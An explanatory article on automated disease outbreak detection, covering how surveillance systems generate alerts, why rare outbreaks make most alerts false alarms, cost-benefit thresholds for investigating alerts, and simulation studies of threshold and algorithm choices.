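# Automated outbreak detection and the cost of false alarms to public health agencies

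## How automated outbreak detectors produce alerts

Automated outbreak detection uses software to search health data and public reports for signs that a disease is spreading more than usual. City health departments, national institutes and the World Health Organization (WHO) all rely on it to some degree. The program compares current activity with the expected level, called the baseline, and raises an alert when the gap passes a set threshold. A person then needs to check the possible disease activity. Most of the time they find nothing that needs public health action, which makes the alert a false alarm. Each check takes hours that a small staff could have spent on other work, but issuing fewer alerts or checking them more quickly risks missing a real outbreak.

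Terminology varies. English health staff say "alarms" and WHO staff say "signals". *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, which concerns a project in Ethiopia, uses "alert" only for an event that staff have already verified and judged to need a response. A broader sense that includes unverified output is more useful for counting costs, because the work begins with the first output.

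The data come in two broad forms. Indicator-based surveillance uses counts of patients, cases or laboratory diagnoses, while event-based surveillance uses mostly unstructured material such as media articles, mailing lists and community reports, as *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes. Syndromic surveillance is indicator-based. Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2019), in *Syndromic surveillance*, define it by its use of symptoms and clinical signs that patients and clinicians report before a laboratory confirms a disease. These data are available days earlier than confirmed diagnoses, because people with a fever buy medicine or ring a helpline well before they have a diagnosis. They are also less precise. A person with Legionnaires' disease may be recorded as having a cough, a headache or a fever, among many people who have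 the same symptoms for other reasons.

### Origins and early doubts

In 1993, the parasite *Cryptosporidium* in Milwaukee's water supply caused stomach illness in more than 400,000 people. Investigators later found that sales of antidiarrhoeal medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew about the outbreak. That discovery inspired syndromic surveillance, according to *Syndromic Surveillance* in Issues in Science and Technology. The first systems, in the mid-1990s, focused on influenza, but bioterrorism soon became the stronger motive in the United States. As 1 January 2000 approached, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the Walter Reed Army Institute for Research joined forces in case of an attack around that date. Their system, ESSENCE, now serves health departments across most of the country (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic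 Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*).

The method spread quickly after the attacks of September 2001. New York City set up its emergency department system that autumn, according to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*. Federal preparedness money followed, some of it for BioSense, a national project of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Developers sold ready-made systems, and health departments under hiring freezes found it easier to buy software than to add staff, even though alerts create work that only staff can do. Within a few years, nearly every state and large city had a system running or planned.

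An early critique in Issues in Science and Technology calculated that if each of the roughly 3,000 American counties ran a single system that gave a false alarm once in a thousand days, the country would have three false alarms a day. Real systems might produce more, since each might watch ten or more data series at once. These false alarms would strain budgets and make responders less alert to real events. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, written by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues in a CDC working group, said in 2004 that nobody had yet established how useful such systems were for early detection. It added that as long as terrorism stays extremely unlikely, the share of alerts that point to it will stay near zero.

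### One alert from data to decision

Staff at England's syndromic surveillance service record their decisions about alerts, which makes the service a useful example. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019) obtained the record of 67,505 alerts from August 2013 to October 2015 for *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*. An alert could start with a rise in one region in calls about diarrhoea to the national telephone advice line.

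The call handlers advise the caller and log the complaint as usual, while software extracts anonymised data in the background. Some systems need more preparation at this point. ESSENCE, for example, removes duplicate records and sorts free-text complaints into syndromes, so that "nausea" and "vomiting" both count as gastrointestinal. The detector then estimates a baseline from past data, adjusting for weekdays and holidays, and scores the new total against it. RAMMIE, the English detector, does this every day for more than 12,000 series, broken down by symptom, place and age band. It raises an alert if activity is high for the time of year or has jumped recently, and producing each additional alert takes almost no extra work.

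Next, a surveillance analyst does triage, quickly deciding whether the alert deserves more work. The analyst gives up to three points on each of four questions: how large the excess is, whether the alert repeats a recent one, whether other data systems show the same rise, and whether it runs against the national trend. At about 100 alerts a day, this step takes up the analysts' routine working hours. If the total is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist reviews the data and adds scores for season, geographical clustering, age and severity. Fewer than 600 of the 67,505 alerts have these second-stage scores on record.

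The service then takes no action, keeps monitoring, or notifies public health colleagues. About six alerts in a thousand end in monitoring and one in a thousand in notification. The scores guide this choice but do not determine it. Alerts that led to notification averaged 6.8 points at the first stage, compared with 5.0 for those that led to no action, but some low-scoring alerts were still taken forward.

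The expensive work begins after a health department is notified. According to Issues in Science and Technology, American departments typically first wait a day or two to see whether the count stays high. Waiting takes little effort, but it uses up time that early detection should save. If concern remains, staff identify the patients and talk to their physicians, then order tests, collect specimens and ask other doctors about similar cases. If a hospital expected 50 people with flu-like illness and saw 55, the statistics can't show which five are the excess, so investigators have to look into all 55. Some checks end quickly. Xinhua's *China turns to smart detection for earlier infectious disease warnings* (2026) describes a suspected cluster of three pneumonia patients in Shanghai that investigators ruled out in less than 24 hours. A real outbreak can lead to quarantine or mass vaccination,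 which are costly and contentious even when the cause is certain.

WHO's event-based work follows much the same order with different people. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an unnamed country. An analyst scanning the news finds an article about unexpected deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in a northern province. The analyst compares it with other reports and past records, learns that cholera is unusual there, and consults WHO's cholera experts. The question then goes through the regional office to the country office, whose staff ask the health ministry. Confirmation arrives the next day. An in-depth risk assessment follows within two or three days and leads WHO to notify member states and eventually the public. Headquarters could not do the verification alone, and this is a large part of why WHO has a local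 presence in 147 countries, territories and areas.

Few of the items that outbreak detection systems collect lead to an investigation. WHO's *Health Emergency Information and Risk Assessment* (2018) gave monthly figures of 500,000 pieces of information, 5,000 signals that staff screened, 300 events that they investigated and 10 risk assessments. Software and manual screening together removed 99 percent of the material in the first step. In the second half of 2025, the organisation's European office analysed over 110,000 items and identified 35 new risks and 56 new events, according to WHO/Europe's *2025* (2025). Without this filtering, staff would have too much material to investigate, but a real outbreak that staff or software discard early may not get a second look.

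### Three kinds of detector

The oldest kind of detector applies a statistical rule to case counts. *An Early Warning System Based on Syndromic Surveillance* describes a simple one for migrant centres in Italy, whose staff sent in a paper form each day by fax or email. The system compared each day's incidence with the average for the previous seven days. It raised an alert when that average fell below the 99 percent range around the day's figure, calculated using the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of independent events vary by chance. With a steady population and an average of four new cases a day, eleven cases in a day would raise an alert, but ten would not.

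A seven-day baseline does not account for the season. The Farrington method, among the most widely used, fits a regression model to past data so that the expected count reflects season and long-term trend. It also allows for disease counts varying more than they would by chance alone. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems* (vom Felde genannt Imbusch, Vietor and colleagues, 2026) found that seven of 26 European countries have automated detection, and that several of those seven use a version of the Farrington method.

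Machine-learning models that use health records start from the individual patient. *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing* points out that most clinical information in electronic records is free text. A counting rule cannot use free text until another program has sorted it into categories. In Shanghai, a model scans hospital records for pneumonia that might signal a new disease, using more than 20 labels such as illness in the same family or a stay in an affected area. 刘 (2026), in *数智疾控 翻开“十五五”新篇章*, gives the example of relatives at one address who go to different hospitals with unexplained pneumonia. The model links their cases and prompts a doctor to check, even if no single hospital's daily count has changed.

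The newest kind applies language models to news. At BEACON (2026), an outbreak reporting programme linked to Boston University, a model trained on public health literature extracts key facts from news stories and official reports, and helps staff judge how severe, reliable, relevant and recent a possible event is. Language models also draft each report. Human analysts verify every item, sometimes by talking to people in the region, and edit the draft before publication. The programme published 2,169 reports in its first year, and since November 2025 its reports have fed into WHO's news-scanning system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). WHO added AI functions to EIOS in a version launched in October 2025, according to the EIOS newsletter. *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research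 Centre, concludes that AI can pull scattered outbreak reports together faster than manual review, but that people still need to oversee it.

### How to measure a detector

A hypothetical detector checks for one disease in one city once a week for 1,000 weeks. Ten separate outbreaks occur during that time, each in a different week.

| | Outbreak | No outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 8 | 50 |
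| **No alert** | 2 | 940 |

Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of outbreak-free periods in which it raises no alert, here 940 of 990, or about 95 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that prove to be real outbreaks, here 8 of 58, or 14 percent. A developer could truthfully advertise the first two figures even though 50 of the 58 alerts that staff answer are false.

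Measuring timeliness, or how soon after an outbreak begins the detector flags it, requires dates as well as a table of counts. Buehler and colleagues measure a longer interval, from a person's exposure to the start of a public health intervention, and break it into steps. People have to fall ill and seek care, a clinic has to record the visit and send the data, the algorithm has to run, and an epidemiologist has to decide that the result is worth pursuing. If the data arrive late, the alert will be late even when the algorithm is fast.

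These measures trade off against one another. Lowering the threshold catches more outbreaks but reduces the positive predictive value. Analysing data weekly instead of daily makes it easier to tell an outbreak from noise but delays the alert. Better data or a better algorithm can improve one measure without worsening another.

The table is hard to fill in for a real system. To count missed outbreaks, an agency needs an independent source that caught them. To count false alarms, it has to learn how each alert ended, and only 14 of the 21 national institutes that vom Felde genannt Imbusch and colleagues surveyed received feedback on what others did about their alerts. The columns also depend on judgement. In Buehler and colleagues' view, a statistical deviation is not enough to define an outbreak, and the health department also weighs severity, public concern, the options for control and its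 own resources. The same rise in cases can therefore count as an outbreak in one jurisdiction and a false alarm in another.

### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms come from chance variation in counts, because a detector that runs enough tests will flag some random increases. RAMMIE's specificity is about 99 percent, so running it once a day on 12,000 series would produce about 120 false alarms a day, close to the 100 or so alerts that English analysts actually receive. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but also lowers sensitivity. ESSENCE has a summary method that limits the expected proportion of false alerts among all alerts, so that adding more series does not simply add more false alerts.

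Reporting errors can also cause false alerts. Duplicate records inflate a count, a change of diagnostic codes can move patients from one category to another overnight, and a hospital that sends three days of visits in one batch produces a jump that would exceed almost any threshold. Late reports make recent counts too low. Agencies can catch these errors by inspecting the data before anyone calls a clinic.

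Falsified input is data that someone has faked or altered in order to mislead. In input spoofing, a person fakes the current data, for instance by submitting invented patient visits or planting stories about a nonexistent outbreak. In data poisoning, the person tampers with the data the detector uses to learn or to set its baseline. Lowering the baseline makes ordinary weeks look alarming, and raising it can hide an outbreak. Because a forger may design records to pass routine data checks, confirmation from outside the data stream, such as a call to the clinic that supposedly saw the patients, is more important with falsified input.

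The remaining cause is a real increase that needs no action, such as when flu season begins, a pharmacy chain has a sale on cold medicine, or students skip school in fine spring weather. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* describes how staff in Sydney checked alerts during the 2003 Rugby World Cup. They first compared each alert with historical data on emergency visits. If a seasonal rise was normal at that time of year, they closed the alert as a false alarm, even though the increase was real.

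On 28 November 2003, in its first month of daily use in New York, a new method for finding clusters in space and time flagged fever and flu visits at hospitals in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong only once in 2.7 years, according to *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*. The signal began 12 days into a gradual citywide rise in fever and flu. The cluster was very probably real, but an epidemiologist who already knew that flu was arriving had little new to act on.

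A correct alert can also be useless for other reasons. It may come too late to change anything, give no clue to which patients matter, or arrive with dozens of others. Incident directors preparing for the 2012 London Olympics told the English service that a list of alerts for many syndromes was of little help to a busy person running a response. The service introduced its scoring system to address this. Burkom and colleagues report that ESSENCE's more successful users never base a public health response on an alert alone, and that they value the detection methods more for checking a doctor's suspicion or a rumour than for finding outbreaks unprompted.

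## Why rare outbreaks make most alerts false

A detector can be right on 99 percent of days without an outbreak and still raise mostly false alarms, because those days vastly outnumber outbreaks. A hypothetical agency monitors 1,000 data series, such as fever visits in one district or salmonella cases in one age group, and tests each one daily, for a total of 365,000 tests a year. Twenty outbreaks a year are large enough to detect. For simplicity, each appears in a single series and produces at most one true alert.

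The agency is choosing between two thresholds. The looser one gives a false alarm in 1 percent of tests and catches 80 percent of outbreaks. The stricter one gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of tests and catches 60 percent.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold | Extra alerts from the looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms a year** | 3,650 | 365 | 3,285 |
| **Outbreaks flagged** | 16 | 12 | 4 |
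| **Positive predictive value** | 0.44% | 3.2% | 0.12% |

With the looser threshold, one alert in 229 is real. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even catching all 20 outbreaks would raise the positive predictive value only to 0.54 percent. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but for half the alerts to be real while the detector still caught 12 outbreaks, there could be only 12 false alarms a year, or about one in 30,000 tests.

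An agency's false-alarm rate may also be higher than it expects. A simple method from the CDC compares today's count with the average of the previous seven days and raises an alert if the count is more than three standard deviations higher. If counts follow a normal distribution, they exceed that limit by chance 0.135 percent of the time. But seven days are too few to estimate the average and the spread well, and Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, calculate that the true rate is 1.55 percent. The invented agency would expect about 490 false alarms a year and get about 5,660. The rate is even higher for small counts, because they don't follow a normal distribution. In an example where the baseline counts are all ones and twos, it is 9.5 percent.

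### When an alert is worth investigating

A detector with a low positive predictive value can still be useful if the harm that checking its alerts could prevent outweighs the effort of checking them. People check smoke alarms, for example, even though the alarms are nearly always false.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of investigating it, and *L* the loss that the investigation would avert if it is real. The agency pays *C* either way and averts *L* with probability *p*. Investigating is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

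*p* > *C* / *L*.

*Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) derives a more general rule than this one, with separate costs for false alarms, missed actions and correct decisions. The two rules are the same when the only cost of a false alarm is the investigation.

*L* is usually much smaller than the total harm from an outbreak. If a doctor would have reported the same cluster two days later, *L* is only the harm caused by that two-day delay. Allévius and Höhle think that local people will almost surely notice a large, sudden cluster without a detector, and that detectors are most useful for outbreaks scattered across several regions.

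When the agency chooses a threshold, it should apply the rule only to the extra alerts from the looser one, because it would get the others either way. Of the 3,289 extra alerts, four are real, or one in 822. If an investigation costs $500, the agency spends about $411,000 for each additional outbreak it finds. The looser threshold is worth using only if finding one of those outbreaks averts a greater loss than that.

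For a mild stomach illness, investigating a real outbreak might prevent $50,000 in losses, so an alert is worth investigating only if it has at least a 1 percent chance of being real. Alerts from the stricter threshold have a 3.2 percent chance, but the extra alerts from the looser threshold fall far below 1 percent. The agency would spend $1.64 million investigating them to prevent $200,000 in losses. If the disease is catastrophic and investigating a real outbreak prevents $50 million in losses, an alert needs only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real. The same $1.64 million then prevents $200 million in losses, so the looser threshold is clearly better.

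Between these extremes, the average alert can be a misleading guide to whether a threshold is too loose. Suppose investigating a real outbreak averts $200,000 in losses, so that an alert needs at least a 0.25 percent chance of being real to justify an investigation. Alerts from the looser threshold average 0.44 percent, and the system as a whole saves more than it costs. But the extra alerts it produces average only 0.12 percent, and the agency would be about $840,000 a year better off with the stricter threshold. Checking only whether the system paid for itself would miss this.

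The outbreaks that a stricter threshold misses also tend to be small. In a simulation from *An integer-valued time series model for multivariate surveillance* (2018), tightening the significance level from 5 to 1 percent cut detection of small outbreaks from 80 to about 55 percent, but the detector still found 98.5 percent of outbreaks twice as large. Some small outbreaks end on their own, so finding them averts little. Others are the early days of a large outbreak, which the stricter threshold would find later. The case for the looser threshold depends heavily on which kind is more common and on how much a few days' warning is worth.

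### When alerts outnumber the staff to check them

The rule treats each alert separately, as if the agency always had the resources for one more investigation. In practice, the same few people check every alert, so a false alarm can delay the investigation of a real outbreak.

The looser threshold produces about ten alerts a day and the stricter one about one. Suppose staff can check 12 alerts a day, in order of arrival. In the simplest textbook queue, where arrivals and checking times both vary at random, the average time from an alert to the end of its check is one day divided by the spare capacity, which is the number of alerts staff can check in a day minus the number that arrive. This time is an eleventh of a day with one alert a day and half a day with ten. If illness or holidays reduce capacity to 10.5 checks a day, the time with ten alerts a day rises to two days, even though staff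 can still keep up on average.

If they can check only eight a day, the backlog grows by two alerts a day. After a month, 60 alerts are waiting and a new one waits more than a week. After 100 days, the wait is 25 days, by which time many outbreaks will be obvious or over. Each false alarm delays every alert behind it in the queue by an eighth of a day.

The agency could avoid the backlog by checking eight randomly chosen alerts each day and discarding the rest. It would then find about 13 of the 16 outbreaks that the detector flagged. With the stricter threshold, it would find 12 with roughly one check a day. If staff could check only five alerts a day, they would find eight outbreaks with the looser threshold. The agency would find more outbreaks with the looser threshold than with the stricter one only if staff could check more than about seven and a half alerts a day.

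When staff are fully occupied, *C* therefore has to include both wages and the harm from delaying other alerts. This harm can rise sharply as the delay grows. McBrien, Kleinman and colleagues (2010) modelled an anthrax release in *Use of outcomes to evaluate surveillance systems for bioterrorist attacks* and found that a delay from day four to day five did more harm than a delay from day one to day two. A slightly longer queue of alerts might therefore do much more damage than a short one.

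Burkom and colleagues suggest that agencies limit their alert lists to what they have the resources to investigate. Someone monitoring a whole country might look only at alerts with at least five to ten cases. A limit based on staffing keeps the queue short, but it can exclude alerts that would pass the cost-benefit test. For a catastrophic disease, it may be better to hire more people or find a quicker way to check alerts. Staff could also do better than choosing alerts at random if they could tell which were more likely to be real.

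### Correcting for many tests

The agency gets so many false alarms partly because it runs so many tests, which statisticians call the multiple-testing problem. If it tests 1,000 independent series a day, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of a day without a false alarm is only about one in 23,000. Even at a 0.1 percent rate, there is at least one false alarm on 63 percent of days.

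The recurrence interval is a common way to express a false-alarm rate as a length of time. For a daily test, the interval in days is one divided by the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. A p-value of 0.01 therefore gives an interval of 100 days. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, a tutorial for a widely used cluster-detection program, warns that the usual scientific cutoff of 0.05 would give about 18 false signals a year for just one disease analysed daily.

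New York City's system for finding disease clusters uses a 100-day recurrence interval as its cutoff, according to *Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance, New Jersey*, so each analysis should produce at most about one false signal every 100 days. But the city ran 38 analyses every day, according to *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City*, so chance alone could produce up to about 139 signals a year. The interval accounts for repeating a test each day, but not for how many diseases an agency tests for. The invented agency's looser threshold is also a 100-day recurrence interval. To have only one false alarm a month across all 1,000 series, the agency would need an interval of about 82 years.

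New Jersey used the same 100-day cutoff for Legionnaires' disease but varied its response. If a cluster had an interval of less than a year, only two or three cases, or a large radius, investigators might only watch it in later weekly analyses. For stronger signals, they immediately looked for exposures the patients shared. This saves work on weak signals without discarding them, though it will delay the investigation of some real outbreaks.

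Searching a map creates the same problem within a single analysis, because there may be hundreds of thousands of combinations of area and period to check for a cluster. The scan statistic, which SaTScan uses, finds the most unusual combination and compares it with the most unusual one in each of many random data sets, typically 999, so that the size of the search does not inflate the false-alarm rate. Researchers disagree more about how to adjust for repeating the whole search every day. Allévius and Höhle recount a dispute in which critics argued that the stated significance level was unrelated to how often false alarms would occur. The method's inventor replied that most of this was a misunderstanding, and a third party then argued that both sides were wrong. *Assessing spatial variability in observed infectious disease spread* concludes that an exact adjustment seems infeasible, and that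 adjusting at all may cause agencies to miss real outbreaks.

An agency could instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) applies the standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, to many data streams at once. If the invented agency accepted a rate of 10 percent, it would rank its 1,000 p-values each day from smallest to largest. The limit for the smallest would be 0.1 divided by 1,000, or 0.0001, and the limit would rise by 0.0001 with each rank. The agency would find the last p-value within its limit, then raise an alert for that series and every series ranked before it.

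This makes the threshold depend on how many series rise at once. If an outbreak raises one series on a day when nothing else is unusual, its p-value must be 0.0001 or lower, a tenth of the agency's stricter threshold. If an event raises ten series together, each p-value need only be 0.001 or lower. The procedure is therefore better at detecting a wave of illness across a region than a small cluster at one restaurant.

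Even with a 10 percent rate each day, most of the year's alerts could be false. Every alert on a day without an outbreak is false, and the procedure will raise at least one on about 10 percent of those days if the series are independent. That comes to roughly 35 days a year, while only 20 outbreaks occur.

Online methods control the false discovery rate across a continuing sequence of tests. Earlier versions had trouble when real events were very rare or when each day's result depended on the previous day's, both of which are normal in disease surveillance. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) introduced rules that lose less of their ability to detect events under those conditions. *Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026) adapts the idea to infectious disease counts and applies it to COVID-19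 data, testing with each new count whether cases are rising.

These corrections don't add information about whether people are ill. They mostly change the threshold, and a stricter threshold requires an outbreak to grow larger before it raises an alert. If the number of extra cases doubles every four days, doubling the number required for an alert delays it by four days. An agency can instead run fewer statistical tests by combining data series, as Boston and New York did when they pooled symptom counts across hospitals. But if all the extra patients go to one hospital, they may not stand out in the city's total, as noted in the early critique in Issues in Science and Technology.

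### Deciding what to do after an alert

An investigation is usually one of several steps, which differ greatly in cost. Willis and Moore (2014), in *Improving the Value of Analysis for Biosurveillance*, use a decision tree to work out when a health department should go beyond investigating and intervene. In their invented example, a disease event occurs in 20 of 100 cases. The system flags 34 cases, 18 of them correctly. After an alert, the expected loss is 197 units if the department intervenes and 2,118 if it does not, so it should intervene. Over all cases, using the system reduces the expected loss from 230 to 157. Perfect information would reduce it to 22, so no detector could be worth more than 208 units.

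The result depends on how common their events are. With the same losses, intervening is worthwhile only if an alert has at least about a 6 percent chance of being real, and theirs has a 53 percent chance. At the invented agency's stricter threshold, an alert has only a 3.2 percent chance of being real. Intervening would then have an expected loss of about 247, compared with about 127 for carrying on, so the agency should carry on even though the intervention and the disease are the same.

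The result is the same for anthrax, but on a larger scale. McBrien and colleagues assume that an alarm leads to preventive antibiotics for a region of about 2.5 million people, at $638 a course. A false alarm would then waste about $1.6 billion. Detecting a real attack in the first three days, instead of on the ninth, would save about $18 billion, including the value they place on lives. On those figures, giving out the drugs is justified only if the chance of an attack is above roughly 8 percent. An alert well below that threshold can still justify a phone call, because an attack could be catastrophic.

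Quick checks before full investigations can narrow this gap. Suppose the invented agency uses the looser threshold and gives each alert a 20-minute triage that passes 90 percent of real outbreaks and 5 percent of false alarms. Triage of ten alerts a day takes a little over three hours. About 197 alerts a year go on to a full investigation, and about 14 of them (7 percent) are real. The agency finds two more outbreaks than it would with the stricter threshold and does about half as many full investigations. This benefit depends on the assumed triage rates. If triage passed only 70 percent of real outbreaks, the agency would find about 11, and the stricter threshold would be better.

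Izadi and Buckeridge have modelled the whole sequence of decisions as a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions over time when nobody can see the true situation directly. The model keeps a running probability that an outbreak is under way and updates it as evidence arrives. It then searches for the action with the lowest expected cost, counting what that action might reveal as well as its immediate effect. Waiting a day, for instance, has a cost if there is an outbreak but may also show that there isn't one.

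Their first version, *Optimizing Anthrax Outbreak Detection Using Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used this method to decide when a detector should raise an alarm, and improved both sensitivity and timeliness. The later one, *Optimizing the response to surveillance alerts in automated surveillance systems* (2011), left the alerts unchanged and used the method to decide how staff should respond to them. On average, the resulting strategy confirmed 80 percent of outbreaks before the fifth day after an attack, at considerably lower cost than the response strategies then in use. This suggests that agencies can reduce the cost of false alarms without changing the detector. However, the advantage was for anthrax, where delay is exceptionally costly. To use the method for anything else, an agency would need to supply its own costs and probabilities.

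Other models use different evidence to update the probability. In *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations*, Shatskikh and Ludkovski (2015) combine information from several connected populations, so that what happens in one place affects the decision to announce an epidemic in another. A much simpler rule is to wait for a second alert. In *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*, Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009) added simulated influenza outbreaks to real emergency department data from Pennsylvania. For the same number of false alarms, SaTScan users who waited for alerts on two consecutive days would have started investigating the outbreaks sooner than those who acted on a single alert. Waiting adds a day, but it removes so many isolated false alarms that the agency can use a lower threshold.

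### How many false alarms are worth tolerating?

The case for accepting many false alarms is strongest when the first check of an alert is cheap and the disease becomes much worse with each day of delay. A one-day delay in treatment early in an anthrax outbreak can lead to thousands of additional deaths, according to *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006). If the invented agency's looser threshold raises the chance of early detection by 20 percentage points and early detection saves $18 billion, the extra false alarms are worth their cost of $1.64 million a year as long as attacks are expected more often than about once in 2,200 years. This calculation leaves out every other disease that the extra alerts might reveal.

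Poor data strengthen the argument for checking early. Parag and colleagues show that under-reporting and late reporting both delay the point at which a growing epidemic crosses a threshold, and that the delays add up. If health services report only half of infections, and do so one doubling time late, the reported count crosses the threshold two doubling times after the true count did, when there are four times as many infections. When an epidemic is shrinking, the two errors partly cancel out. In simulations based on COVID-19, flawed data delayed the best time to start a lockdown by two to four weeks, but delayed the best time to end one by less than a week. Parag and colleagues conclude that this may justify acting earlier in a growing epidemic, even if that means more false alarms. The argument is stronger for investigations, which cost far less than the lockdowns they studied.

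Agencies seldom have measurements of *p*, *C* or *L*. Nobody can tell from experience whether a city should expect an anthrax attack once in 200 years or once in 20,000, yet the looser threshold is an excellent investment at the first rate and a waste of money at the second. Anyone who assumes a large enough disaster can justify almost any number of false alarms. More ordinary quantities, such as the number of detectable outbreaks each year, are also uncertain. If that number were five instead of 20, each additional outbreak found would cost about $1.64 million rather than $411,000.

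The early critique in Issues in Science and Technology found no formal studies of the cost or cost-effectiveness of syndromic surveillance, even though it described responding to alerts as the most important cost. New York's health department estimated that its system cost $150,000 a year, but that figure combined maintenance with routine follow-up, so it doesn't give the cost of a false alarm. Willis and Moore call their numbers "purely notional" and accept that real analyses cannot be so precise. Their example also covers only one decision, so it leaves out the costs of repeated false alarms, including lost confidence in the system. Parag and colleagues also say the costs that determine the right threshold are sometimes unknown.

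Rough figures are still enough for some decisions. If an investigation costs between $200 and $2,000, the invented agency's extra alerts are worth checking only if finding an outbreak prevents at least $160,000 to $1.6 million in harm. A mild stomach illness falls below that range and a catastrophic disease far above it, so more precise figures would not change either decision. For the many diseases in between, an agency needs to know how many of its own alerts prove real and how long they take to check.

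## Simulation studies of thresholds and algorithms

Records of real outbreaks are a poor test for a detector because there are few confirmed outbreaks and others go unrecognised. Researchers therefore add artificial outbreaks to the data. They know the date and size of each one, so they can measure how many the detector flags, how late it flags them, and how often it raises an alert when they added nothing.

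Some researchers add simulated outbreak cases to real counts, and others simulate the whole series. Real counts include holidays, reporting errors and unusual weeks, but they can also contain real outbreaks that the researchers mistake for ordinary weeks. A fully simulated series has no unidentified outbreaks, but its realism depends on the formula used to generate it.

### Choosing a threshold in Songjiang

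Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *How to select a proper early warning threshold*, used real counts from Songjiang, a district of Shanghai, to test thresholds for China's national alert system. For rare and severe diseases such as plague and cholera, the system usually raises an alert at a single case. For common diseases, it uses the moving percentile method. To judge week 10 of 2014, for example, the system takes the 25 weekly counts from weeks 8 to 12 of the five previous years. If the threshold is the 80th percentile, it raises an alert when the new count is higher than about 80 percent of those counts. The window moves forward each week, so the system always compares counts from the same time of year.

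In week 8 of 2014, Songjiang had 26 cases of chickenpox. The 40th percentile for that week was 22 cases and the 90th was 34, so only the lower threshold would have raised an alert.

The choice of percentile largely determines how many alerts staff receive. If a disease stays as common as before, about a fifth of weeks will exceed the 80th percentile even without outbreaks, producing around ten alerts a year for each disease in each district. The national disease control centre recommended the 80th percentile for all six diseases in the study: chickenpox, mumps, influenza, rubella, scarlet fever, and hand, foot and mouth disease. Together, these diseases produced about three-quarters of the system's alerts in Shanghai.

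To choose local thresholds, Wang and colleagues compared 12 percentiles with what they called a gold standard. Under this standard, a week was an outbreak if cases exceeded the average of the previous five years by more than two standard deviations. For chickenpox the limit was 61.34 cases, and only week 49 exceeded it in 2014, with 65 cases.

| Chickenpox threshold | Alert in week 49 | Extra alerts in 2014 | Weeks in agreement with the gold standard |
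|---|---|---|---|
| **40th percentile** | Yes | 22 | 58% |
| **75th percentile** | Yes | 5 | 90% |
| **80th percentile** | No | 4 | 90% |
| **95th percentile** | No | 2 | 94% |

The chosen threshold was the 75th percentile, the highest that still flagged week 49. At the 80th percentile, the detector missed that week but still raised four other alerts, and that one miss reduced its measured sensitivity from 100 percent to zero.

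The gold standard was also a statistical rule, not based on outbreak investigations. It used one limit for the whole year, so it was most likely to mark weeks when chickenpox normally peaks. Week 49 did not exceed the 80th percentile for the time of year, which means that about a fifth of the comparison weeks in earlier years had at least as many cases. That week may have been an ordinary December week, and one of the "extra" alerts may have been a real cluster in a quieter season. For rubella, the same procedure selected the 45th percentile, which would flag more than half of all ordinary weeks, but it still caught only half of the weeks that the gold standard marked.

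The second part of the study had a firmer basis because it used inserted outbreaks. For each disease, Wang and colleagues took the daily pattern of one confirmed local outbreak and scaled it to half, one, two and three times the usual number of cases. They inserted each version once a month into the data for 2015, making 288 outbreaks in total. The local and national thresholds both detected almost all of them. The two thresholds were the same for mumps and scarlet fever. For the other diseases, the local thresholds were lower, so they detected outbreaks sooner but gave more false alarms. For chickenpox, they detected the smallest outbreaks two days sooner, but the two largest sizes only half a day sooner.

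Wang and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for a dangerous disease that health workers can control, and a higher one for a mild disease that is expensive to investigate. This is the same reasoning as comparing *C* with *L*, although they did not estimate the cost of the extra false alarms.

### How the Farrington and CUSUM methods work

The moving percentile method makes no allowance for trends. If a disease becomes more common every year, ordinary weeks will exceed the old percentiles more and more often. The Farrington method corrects for this. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, describe the original version, which works in five steps:

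1. Collect past counts from the same time of year, such as the same week and the three weeks on either side of it in each of the last five years.
2. Fit a regression model to them to estimate this week's expected count. Include a trend only if it is statistically significant, there are enough years of data, and it does not push the estimate beyond the range of past counts.
3. Give less weight to unusually high past counts, so that an old outbreak does not inflate the baseline, and fit the model again.
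4. Calculate an upper limit, *U* = *μ* + *z*√(*φμ* + *V*). Here *μ* is the expected count, *z* sets how strict the test is, *φ* measures how much more the counts vary than they would by chance alone, and *V* is the uncertainty in *μ*.
5. Raise an alert if the new count is above *U*.

Allévius and Höhle apply a simplified version to one strain of meningococcal disease in Germany. For January 2008 the upper limit was 21.1 cases and the actual count was 13, so there was no alert. Other reasonable assumptions about how the counts vary raised the limit to about 24.

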